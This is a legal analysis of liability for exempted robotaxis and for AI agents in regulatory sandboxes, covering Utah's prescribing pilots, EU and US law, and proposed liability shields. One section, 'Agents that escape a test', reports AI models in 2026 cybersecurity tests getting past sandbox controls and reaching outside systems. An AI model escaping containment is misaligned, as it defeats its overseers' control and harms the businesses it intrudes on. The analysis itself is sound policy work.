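| B: no airbag | 50% | 40% | 20% | $1.6 million |
| C: driving in forbidden rain | 95% | 70% | 66.5% | $5.32 million |

A claim for the same injury is worth more than three times as much in the rain case as in the airbag case. These figures exclude legal costs and punitive damages. Punitive damages would widen the gap, because the case for them is much stronger against a company that ignores a federal limit on its cars than against one that had permission to leave out an airbag.

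In Version B, the passenger should sue over the driving as well as the airbag, because the software detected the pedestrian too late. If the driving claim has the same odds as in Version A, she has a 45 percent chance of winning it, and she has a 20 percent chance of winning the airbag claim. If the two outcomes were independent, her chance of winning at least one claim would be 1 − (0.55 × 0.80), or 56 percent, and her case would be worth $4.48 million. They probably aren't independent, since one jury would hear both claims, but the case is worth at least the $3.6 million that the driving claim is worth by itself.

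### Which question matters most

The formula multiplies the two chances, so halving either one halves the recovery. The most important question is therefore the one with the least certain answer, and that question differs between the versions. The next table changes one chance at a time while holding the other at its original value.

| Version | Preemption odds vary | Expected recovery | Trial odds vary | Expected recovery |
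|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% to 100% | $3.2 to $4.0 million | 25% to 75% | $1.8 to $5.4 million |
| B | 20% to 80% | $0.64 to $2.56 million | 30% to 50% | $1.2 to $2.0 million |
| C | 90% to 100% | $5.04 to $5.6 million | 50% to 85% | $3.8 to $6.46 million |

In the missed-pedestrian version, the trial matters far more than preemption. The range is wide because the car's records could show either a rare failure or the tenth late detection that month. The pedestrian's lawyer should spend money on software experts and getting those records, and relatively little on preemption.

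The value of the airbag claim, by contrast, depends mostly on NHTSA's reasons for the waiver, which the lawyer can read in the Federal Register before filing. If the agency stressed the danger of airbags, the claim may be worth about $640,000, which may not cover the cost of the experts. If the agency mentioned only the crash tests, the claim is worth four times as much.

The value of the rain claim depends on causation. If the software would have missed the pedestrian on a dry night too, the odds of winning at trial fall to 50 percent, as in Version A. They might rise to 85 percent if an expert can convincingly reconstruct the stopping distances.

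The division of fault matters less unless the injured person's share is large. In Version A, each additional 10 percentage points of fault assigned to the pedestrian reduces the expected recovery by $450,000. But many states bar recovery when the injured person bears about half the fault or more, and there a pedestrian found 60 percent at fault would recover nothing.

### Common mistakes

The exemption is not federal approval of the driving software, though a company's lawyers may treat it that way because NHTSA asks applicants for so much information about the software. When NHTSA considered Nuro's delivery vehicle, a safety group asked it to examine whether the vehicle would brake for an object behind it. The agency declined, explaining that the rear-visibility standard did not cover how the vehicle reacted and that setting requirements for braking by software would take research that was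 not feasible for one exemption. It added that Nuro still had to guard against defects, and that the agency would use its recall powers if the software did not brake properly. A lawyer who wrongly gave Version A the 50 percent preemption odds of Version B would value the claim at $2 million instead of $3.6 million, and might refuse a settlement that Pellam ought to accept.

The injured person's lawyer may make the opposite mistake and present the exemption as an admission that the car is dangerous, although Pellam had to argue that it was safe. Most robotaxis on American roads comply with every federal standard and need no exemption, as Sidley points out, but that compliance is no evidence that they drive better than Pellam's. The safety advocate Cathy Chase told Axios that there is "no evidence yet that they're safe". Her objection is to deploying autonomous vehicles in large numbers, and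 it would apply to compliant robotaxis as much as to exempt ones. If the passenger's lawyer expected the word "exemption" to shock the jury and doubled the trial odds in Version B to 80 percent, the airbag claim would seem worth $3.2 million, and the passenger might turn down $2 million for a claim actually worth $1.6 million.

Some lawyers will read the list of waived standards but not the operating conditions. In Version C, a complaint that alleged only bad software would probably have the same odds of success as in Version A, reducing the pedestrian's expected recovery by about $1.7 million. The lawyer also has to check for later changes to the conditions, which NHTSA makes in public letters, according to its Federal Register notice on Zoox's application. A lawyer who relied on the original published terms could accuse Pellam of breaking a rain limit that NHTSA had since relaxed, or miss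 one that it had added a week before the crash.

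## AI agents operating in regulatory sandboxes

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending an order to a pharmacy or moving money between accounts. Some states now let companies try agents on the public in regulatory sandboxes. Someone hurt by an agent would start by reading the permission, as the pedestrian's lawyer did in the Pellam case, but this permission is of a different kind. No regulator has written a standard for agents as detailed as FMVSS 135, the brake standard, so there is no numbered paragraph to waive. The regulator usually relaxes a licensing rule instead, such as the rule that only a licensed professional may prescribe drugs. In doing so, it does not find the software as safe as a compliant product, because no compliant product exists.

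Preemption also matters much less for AI agents, because Congress has not enacted a statute for them with a clause like section 30103(b). A state sandbox is itself state law, so it cannot preempt state tort claims as a federal exemption might. The company has to show that the state legislature eliminated the injured person's claim.

### From application to exit

Utah has the most developed sandbox program. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), amended in 2026, an applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the trial, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that the trial is suitably small. The applicant also names the state rule that blocks its product. For a medical product, outside clinicians and a working group of the state's medical board review the proposal, and most applicants revise it several times. The agency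 that enforces the rule and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must then both sign the agreement.

The agreement must specify which rule the state is relaxing, the limits on use, the safeguards, what the company must tell consumers, and what it must report. The office audits the company during the agreement. An agreement runs for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions of the same length. The office can end it at any time for any reason, and the ordinary rule then applies again.

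The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2025), part of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, lets a company test a system without a license for up to 36 months, and longer for good cause. The company reports quarterly to the state's Department of Information Resources. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, but the program has been slow to start. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reported that the state had yet to appoint its AI council, and that the sandbox already running was a separate one for government agencies.

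The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, and the version adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2, 2026. A company agrees on a plan with the national authority, which supervises the trial and writes an exit report. The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025, including an EU-level sandbox, so a lawyer should work from the consolidated text.

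The federal SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, is still a bill. It would let a company ask the White House science office for a two-year waiver of federal rules that hold back its AI product, and renew the waiver for up to ten years in all. Like the vehicle bills, it lapses in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### What the sandbox laws provide on harm

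Under Article 57(12) of the AI Act, the clearest of these texts, companies in a sandbox "shall remain liable under applicable Union and national liability law for any damage" that the experiment causes to third parties. But the authorities impose no fines under the Act on a company that keeps to its plan and follows their guidance in good faith. A company would gain little by arguing that its own users are not "third parties", because the article does not remove users' ordinary claims.

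Utah's statute is less direct about injury suits. A participant must still obey every law that its agreement has not "expressly waived or modified", so a patient's rights depend partly on how the office drafts each agreement.

The Texas chapter does not mention injury suits. It describes the program as a way to obtain "legal protection and limited access to the market". The phrase "legal protection" more naturally refers to the protections in the next subsections, which bar the attorney general from bringing charges, and state agencies from imposing fines or suspending licenses, for breaking a waived rule. Neither limit applies to an injured person, but a company may argue that "legal protection" also includes protection from lawsuits. Texas also requires the department to keep participants' trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential, which may leave an injured person with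 few records to consult before filing suit.

The SANDBOX Act would waive federal rules, which do not include negligence law. A company could still argue that a negligence verdict obstructs the federal sandbox, as Honda argued about airbags in *Geier*, so the wording on private suits in any final version of the Act would matter more than it would in a state program.

| Scheme | What the regulator lifts | Longest trial | Injury claims |
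|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | State rules named in the agreement | 36 months with extensions | Survive unless expressly waived; wording varies by agreement |
| Texas | Licensing and other state rules | 36 months, longer for good cause | Not mentioned |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Federal agency rules | 10 years with renewals | State tort law is outside the waiver; *Geier* arguments possible |
| EU AI Act, Article 57 | Fines only | Set in the sandbox plan | Expressly preserved |

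### Utah's prescribing pilots

Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets these terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the service began in January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the list of eligible drugs had 191 entries, including psychiatric medications and birth control. The original list also included apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause fatal bleeding in some patients.

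The state gave Doctronic mostly a promise of non-enforcement. The Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to act against the company for unlawful practice when its software renews a prescription, and not to discipline the physician named on the renewal for relying on the software. The promise to Doctronic holds only "so long as Participant abides by the terms of this Agreement". A robotaxi company that breaks a condition of its exemption probably keeps the exemption until NHTSA acts, but Doctronic's protection could end as soon as it breaches the agreement. Doctronic would cite another clause, which gives it a chance to fix a failure before the agreement becomes void.

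One clause of Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserves the legal remedies of anyone the software harms, and another preserves those of users and third parties. But the state also excused the software from the telehealth law's requirement that providers keep patients' medical records and make them available, which could make a lawsuit harder. Doctronic did promise to log every decision its system makes, so a patient's lawyer should demand the logs early.

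In October 2026 Utah went further and let software write initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other pilots announced at the same time, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the acne company, Nolla Health, charges from $4.99 a month. Its software may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

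Both pilots loosen physician review in stages. The Doctronic figures below come from its agreement, and the Nolla figures from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, for the first 250 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
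| 2 | Physicians review every renewal afterwards, for the next 1,000 patients | Physicians review weekly, afterwards, once the software agrees with them at least 95% of the time and has missed no mandatory stop |
| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians review at least 10% each month, and every reported injury |

The details have already changed once. Doctronic must now complete 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, before that group can move to the second stage, and the office has removed two drugs from the list. Press and official accounts of Nolla's final stage also differ on how often physicians draw the sample. A lawyer should therefore check whether an agreement was in force on the day of the prescription and, if so, get that version. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and its software cannot renew prescriptions after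 that without an extension.

### Who pays for a bad prescription

A patient taking apixaban might tell the software in the chat that he had a bleeding ulcer in the spring, then bleed again after it renews the drug anyway. In the first stage, a physician would have approved the renewal, so the patient would have an ordinary malpractice claim against the physician, and against Doctronic if it employs the physician. In the third stage, probably no physician would have seen the renewal before he took the pills.

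The office responds that every refill still goes out under the name of a licensed physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol set for the software. The patient can therefore sue the physician, but must still prove negligence. If nobody reviewed the case, the patient must find the mistake in the protocol, the supervision or the software. The claim against the company then matters most, and it is much more like a suit over a robotaxi than a suit against a doctor.

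An injured patient has good evidence of the standard the software should have met. In its proposal, Doctronic promised that prescription renewals would "meet or exceed traditional clinical standards" and that the software would screen for new medical events. A broken promise to a regulator helped the patient in *Chambers v. Osteonics*, the hip-implant case, and it should help here. Doctronic will cite the study in its proposal, in which its software's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care visits. Those visits were not renewals, so the study proves little about whether the software notices that a long-standing drug has become dangerous.

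In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot at once, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still checking every renewal. That is a reasonable defense of the first stage but not of the third, when physicians check only a sample. A plaintiff could use the letter to show that Doctronic knew early on that the state's medical board doubted the safeguards.

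An injured patient with a strong claim will recover little if the company cannot pay. The office states that participants must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure before they enroll a patient. The Doctronic agreement as signed has no insurance clause, only a general duty to have sufficient financial resources, and the contract changes the office has since described concern the review stages and the drug list. Self-insurance is little more than a promise to pay from the company's own funds, which a start-up may not have when a judgment arrives years later. The physician's policy might not cover a prescription the physician never saw. The state will not make up the difference, because the statute exempts it from responsibility for participants' losses and Doctronic agreed to hold it harmless.

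Utah's malpractice law may further limit what a patient harmed by an AI agent can recover. It caps damages for pain and suffering and defines health care providers broadly, so a company whose agent prescribes drugs may claim the cap while arguing elsewhere that it only supplies software.

### A narrower clause for Nolla

Nolla's agreement preserves fewer remedies than Doctronic's. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) preserves remedies only for a user or third party who "is physically harmed as a result of using the Participant's AI technology", and even then "Except as related to the relief granted in this Agreement". Doctronic's agreement has neither limit.

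Nolla could use the exception against a patient. Suppose a pregnant woman tells the software about her pregnancy and it prescribes tretinoin anyway. Nolla might argue that her complaint is really that software, not a doctor, wrote the prescription, and that the state had permitted this.

She should win that argument. The prescription was outside the pilot, because the agreement covers only what Nolla's proposal allows and pregnancy was one of the mandatory stops. She also never signed the agreement, and a company and a state office cannot ordinarily sign away someone else's claim. The statute describes the relief as being allowed to deploy AI despite a rule, with cure periods, lower fines and safeguards. The office reads its agreements as covering only state enforcement and writes that they "do not grant a liability shield".

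The clause's limit to people who are "physically harmed" matters less for an acne-treatment agent such as Nolla than it would for other agents. The clause does not cover a Nolla user whose medical data leaks, although that user's claim survives under the general rule that unwaived laws still apply. If Utah copied the clause into an agreement for an agent that pays bills or files tax returns, it would cover almost none of the likely injuries.

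Nolla's patients are better off than Doctronic's in one respect, because Nolla's agreement forbids the company to use its terms of service to "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Doctronic's agreement as signed has no such ban. Nolla also had to submit its terms to the office before launch. It is unclear whether the ban covers an arbitration clause. Nolla would say that arbitration changes where a patient brings a claim, not how much the company owes, and many courts would probably agree.

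State relief also does not change federal law, so Utah cannot waive the Food and Drug Administration's rules on medical devices, which may cover software that diagnoses patients. Unlike Utah's permission, premarket approval from the agency, if ever granted, could block some claims against the software's maker under *Riegel*.

### European product liability from December 9, 2026

An injured person in the European Union will soon have an easier route to compensation than one in Utah. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. American courts are still deciding whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in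 Florida let product claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed, but the ruling does not bind other judges.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive gives help with the first and last. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
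- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned during normal use.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Article 57(12) of the AI Act withholds fines from companies in a sandbox but does not suspend the Act's requirements. Once the safety requirements for high-risk systems apply, a company in a sandbox that misses one may therefore escape a fine and still face the second presumption, that its product was defective, in an injury claim. An American exemption lifts the standard, so the injured person has no such violation to plead.

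The directive gives a company a defense if its product was defective because it complied with legal requirements. The defense is narrow because the law must have required the flaw. For example, a company could use it if a binding rule required an agent to act on every instruction within one second, leaving no time for a safety check. A sandbox permission does not qualify because it does not require the flaw. Official guidance during the trial probably does not qualify either, unless the authority made it binding. A company that merely met every rule can still offer its compliance as evidence, much as it could under the American compliance defense.

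The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes purely financial loss, as well as property and data used only for work. A family can claim if a shopping agent wipes their photographs, but if it books them the wrong flights, they must rely on contract law or ordinary negligence under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

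### Agents that escape a test

Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean a sealed computing environment for testing software. In 2026, AI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got past such controls and gained access to outside systems, in an incident that GovTech described as involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Like the cyclist, the victims of such an escape have not agreed to the risk or had a chance to avoid it, but they are usually businesses that lose time and money rather than people who are physically injured.

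The company that ran the test may argue that the AI Act does not apply, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market. That exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions." The parties could dispute whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing, since nobody planned it. The Act's definition refers to testing a system for its intended purpose, which favors the company. The exclusion would not help if the model was already on the market.

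That argument should not decide the victim's civil claim. The exclusion limits the duties the AI Act imposes and the fines for breaching them, but the victim sues under national tort law, which Article 2(8) does not mention. If the exclusion applies, the victim cannot point to a breach of the Act as evidence of fault and may have no regulator's findings to rely on. The victim can still prove that the company was careless, for instance because it gave a model trained to break into computers a working internet connection.

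Under the product directive, a company is not liable for a product that it never placed on the market or put into service, which may include an unreleased model in an internal test. The directive also protects only natural persons, so a business cannot claim under it.

American law has no equivalent research exemption, but the victim faces other obstacles. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, allows private suits, but it excludes claims for negligently designed software and requires intentional access. The company will argue that nobody meant the model to leave the test. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that an intrusion is trespass only if it damages the computer system or impairs how it works, so the victim might have no trespass claim if the model only viewed data.

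Negligence seems the obvious claim, but many states do not let a stranger recover purely financial losses for negligence. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers after a gas leak forced thousands of residents to leave, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. A business that shut its servers for three days after an agent broke in could face the same objection. It could reply that the agent entered its own system, whereas the gas company never touched the shops. Its claim would be stronger if the agent deleted or altered files, although courts disagree on whether data counts as property for this purpose.

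## Whether an exemption or safe harbor should limit liability

Courts have left open whether a person hurt by an exempt product may sue, and for how much. The drafters of the next exemption could settle both questions in a sentence or two. Section 30113 contains no such provision, and Utah wrote a different one into each of its prescribing agreements. Whether and how far to limit liability depends on what lawsuits add when a regulator is already involved, and on what happened when lawmakers took away the right to sue.

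### What lawsuits add to regulation

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard theory in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares regulation and liability on four points as ways of making companies careful.

Liability works better than regulation when a company knows more than the regulator about its risks and the cost of reducing them, because the company can weigh one against the other while the regulator may order the wrong precaution. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. A company with $20 million in assets can lose no more than $20 million in a $500 million disaster, so it takes too little care unless a regulator demands more. Regulation also works better when companies are likely to escape suit because the harm is spread thinly, takes years to appear or cannot be traced. Liability has the advantage in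 administrative cost, because lawsuits cost money only when someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to inspect safe and dangerous companies alike.

For robotaxi software, most of these points favor liability, because the company has the driving data, NHTSA has no driving standard, and crashes leave video and an identifiable owner. Ability to pay varies by company. Amazon owns Zoox, while a start-up may have very little money. The case for AI agents is more mixed. A patient whose software renewed the wrong drug may never learn why he fell ill, and no developer could pay for a disaster that killed thousands.

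Shavell concluded that governments should use both safety regulation and tort liability, and that compliance with a rule should not by itself end liability. A rule is suited to the average company, and if following it were enough to avoid liability, no company would do more, even one that posed an unusual risk or could add a precaution cheaply. This argument is stronger for exemptions, which regulators often grant because they do not yet know what the right rule is.

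### The arguments for and against a shield

Shavell's theory assumes that careless people pay for the harm they do, but human drivers mostly don't. California and Texas require drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for each person they injure, and few drivers have assets worth pursuing beyond that.

Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers cause ten injuries like the one in the Pellam crash, each worth $8 million after the victim's share of fault, and a robotaxi fleet causes two. The drivers' insurers pay $300,000 for all ten. If every claim succeeds, the robotaxi company pays $16 million, about 53 times as much, for causing a fifth of the harm. Fares rise to cover it, and some people drive themselves instead, which causes more injuries. This is the best economic argument for a liability shield, and Waymo's early insurance record makes it plausible that robotaxis are much safer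 than human drivers.

In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) supports limiting liability and blames "the industry that profits when people get injured or killed in car accidents". The White House's March 2026 framework for AI legislation also supports limits, warning against "open-ended liability, that could give rise to excessive litigation" (quoted in DHInsights).

Geistfeld proposed more limited protection from liability in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Regulators would test how a car drives before sale, and a manufacturer whose fully working car proved at least twice as safe as a conventional one would have met its tort duty on driving performance. Victims could still sue over malfunctions. This is a sensible exchange, but no current exemption meets its terms, because NHTSA has not set such a test. The proposal would also lead to disputes about what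 counts as a malfunction. For example, Pellam's software failed to recognise a pedestrian in plain view, which might have been a programming error or the limit of what the system had learned.

Requiring human drivers to carry more insurance would also address the insurance gap. A liability shield would instead make the people injured by robotaxis subsidize the technology. If everyone gains from safer cars, it is hard to see why a pedestrian with a brain injury should finance them.

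Opponents of AI liability shields argue that victims lack access to the evidence they need. "Victims can't prove what they can't see," the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, wrote in support of its model bill. The bill would hold developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as the law already does for those who carry out ultrahazardous activities such as blasting. The group also objects that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies that cannot test or repair the underlying model.

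The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers should pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, because afterward the developer could not pay and there might be no working court to order it to. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that came from the same kind of conduct, even if the developer had not acted maliciously.

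Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster that nobody could pay for. The expected harm is $50 million. If the same conduct has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a small harm that does reach court, the punitive award in that case would have to be $500 million for the developer to pay $50 million on average. The logic is sound, but a jury would have to estimate the 1-in-10,000 chance, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. The constitutional limits that Tesla invokes in *Benavides* would also be an obstacle if the small harm was worth only $1 million. Weil's argument is more persuasive as a reason to keep punitive damages than as a way to calculate them.

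### What happened when lawmakers limited liability

Small aircraft provide a rough test of limiting liability. Manufacturers shipped about 18,000 in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits over planes that were decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against the manufacturer once an aircraft or part was 18 years old. Shipments recovered to about 2,800 by 2000, though the economy was also growing.

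In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared accidents before and after the Act for planes that had passed the age limit and younger planes whose makers people could still sue. The end of liability was associated with a drop of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident. Owners who could no longer count on suing the manufacturer retired old planes, flew less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Accidents that a pilot could have prevented fell the most.

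The study is good evidence that a liability shield can improve safety when the user controls the risk. A robotaxi passenger controls almost nothing and a cyclist controls nothing inside the car, so no one's behavior could improve in the same way. A doctor who checks an AI system's advice is more like the pilot. The Act also covered planes designed long before, so the results don't show how a shield affects the design of new products. People who were not aboard could still sue, as could those who proved that the manufacturer had misled the aviation regulator.

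*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines the opposite change, a surge in liability. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants began suing DuPont, which had supplied only the raw Teflon, after the implant maker went bankrupt. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling material for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had only delivered material to specification.

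AI developers can cite this study because they also supply a general-purpose input that other companies build into products. But DuPont earned very little from each implant and had no part in designing it. A developer that sells access to a model earns far more from its customers, can monitor how the model behaves and can change it quickly. The study also counted patents, not injuries, so it cannot show whether patients were better or worse off.

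More liability does not always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo found that state laws limiting doctors' malpractice liability reduced patents for medical devices, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. In a 1993 study of large manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high. It is unknown whether AI liability is near the level at which innovation falls, because courts have so far ordered developers to pay very little.

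Michigan's shield was the broadest of the three. Under a 1995 law, a manufacturer was not liable for an FDA-approved drug that carried its approved label. The law made an exception for companies that had withheld information from the FDA or misrepresented it, but the exception proved nearly useless. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), the Sixth Circuit applied *Buckman* and held that a patient could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found the fraud. The Second Circuit disagreed two years later, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, leaving the conflict unresolved. In 2011, a state appeals court held that the shield also barred Michigan's own claim to recover what its Medicaid program had spent on the painkiller Vioxx.

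Michigan legislators repealed the state's drug shield in 2023. Pfizer had announced in 2007, while the shield was in force, that it would close its Ann Arbor research site, which employed about 2,100 people, but one closure is weak evidence about the shield's effect on jobs. Michigan's experience also can't show whether the shield made drugs less safe, because companies design drugs for the national market and a state with about 3 percent of the population does not change those designs. It does show that patients lose claims they would have had in Ohio, and that a fraud exception that depends on the regulator rarely helps them. A single state's shield for AI would probably work the same way.

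### State safe harbors for AI

Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law is the usual model for a safe harbor. A business sued in tort over a data breach has a complete defense if it proves that it created, maintained and complied with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The program must also suit the business's size and the sensitivity of its data, and the defense does not cover contract claims.

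Ohio's approach depends on mature security frameworks. Security engineers had spent years agreeing on access controls, encryption and logging before Ohio gave their standards legal force. No comparable standard exists for keeping an AI agent from prescribing a dangerous drug. A defense for complying with an immature standard would protect companies that adopt measures nobody has yet shown to work.

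California's SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, began close to Ohio's position and moved away from it. The original version would have let private organizations certify AI systems and made certification a defense to claims for injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "civil immunity". By May 2025 the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had used reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

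The version of California's SB 813 that became law in September 2026 contains neither an exemption nor a safe harbor. It tells a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating independent organizations that assess AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. Under the clause on lawsuits, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill at the same time, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

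The clause will probably help whichever side the audit favors. A developer will argue that a judge can no longer exclude a clean audit as irrelevant, as some judges have excluded evidence of 510(k) clearance for medical devices. An injured person can make the same argument about an audit that found a problem the developer ignored. Because the statute refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed", a company might even offer evidence that it was audited without offering the findings. A judge should not allow this.

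Illinois considered a much broader liability shield in SB 3444. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), developers of frontier models (the most powerful AI systems) would not be liable for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, a developer could instead qualify by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

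The shield would cover only critical harms, meaning disasters with large loss of life or similar consequences, so a developer would be liable for carelessly injuring one person but not for carelessly killing hundreds. Supporters can fairly reply that no company could pay for such a disaster. On Shavell's analysis, though, that inability to pay is a reason to add regulation or compulsory insurance, and publishing a protocol is a weak substitute for either.

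OpenAI supported SB 3444, which PPC Land (2026) called a notable shift for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive legislation. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a competing bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. In April, SB 3444 was still before the Senate's committee on AI and social media.

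A Vermont bill would instead protect companies that only use AI products, according to BillTrack50's summary. They could earn a safe harbor by keeping a documented risk-management policy, while developers would be liable for defective products. An injured person could still sue the developer, who knows how the system works, but that helps only if the developer can pay.

### Federal bills and drafts

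U.S. Congress' *S. 2081* (2025), the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, would "establish immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers". Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill on June 12, 2025. The immunity would cover errors by an AI system that a licensed professional uses in serving a client, and in return the developer would have to publish its model's specifications. According to Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the bill does not create "blanket immunity", and professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

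The closest evidence for this approach comes from small aircraft, where removing the manufacturer's liability made pilots more careful. A doctor with full liability might likewise check the AI system's work. But pilots can see hazards such as darkness, while a doctor may have no way to tell that a fluent recommendation rests on an invented study. The bill also would not fit the last stage of Utah's prescribing pilot programs, when the software renews drugs and no doctor looks at most of the prescriptions, because nobody there uses the system in the way the immunity assumes. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee.

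The White House framework recommends that Congress override state laws on AI development and stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, according to PBS. For example, a developer might avoid a state penalty when a swindler uses its agent to steal from someone's bank account. Proskauer, a law firm, notes that the framework does not grant full immunity because it preserves generally applicable state laws. Another firm, Alston & Bird, finds it unclear how far the limit on third-party conduct is meant to extend. If it covered civil claims, the defrauded customer could sue only the swindler, who would probably have disappeared.

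Congressional drafts have been more protective of lawsuits. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would, for three years, displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office states that the draft would not preempt common-law remedies, and a question-and-answer sheet from Trahan's office adds that these include product liability claims.

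The savings clause would stop a developer from arguing that a lawsuit over careless training is a forbidden state law on development. It might not stop the argument that succeeded in *Geier*, where a savings clause did not prevent conflict preemption. A developer could claim that Congress wanted companies to choose their own safety frameworks, and that a verdict requiring a particular safeguard defeats that purpose. Drafters who want to preserve these lawsuits should rule out implied preemption as well.

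In July the same group of sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private organization to assess their protection against catastrophic risk at least every six months. Under the text published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), that organization, but not the developer, would be immune from claims over any catastrophic risk of a model it assessed.

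The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The injured person would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence in federal court, and could not obtain any documents until the judge had ruled on a motion to dismiss. An organization that followed the Act and its regulations could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. Sponsors might reasonably worry that nobody would audit frontier models if one missed problem could bankrupt the auditor. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and the threat of a negligence suit is one of the few things that would push it to be strict. A cap tied to the auditor's insurance would have kept some of that pressure.

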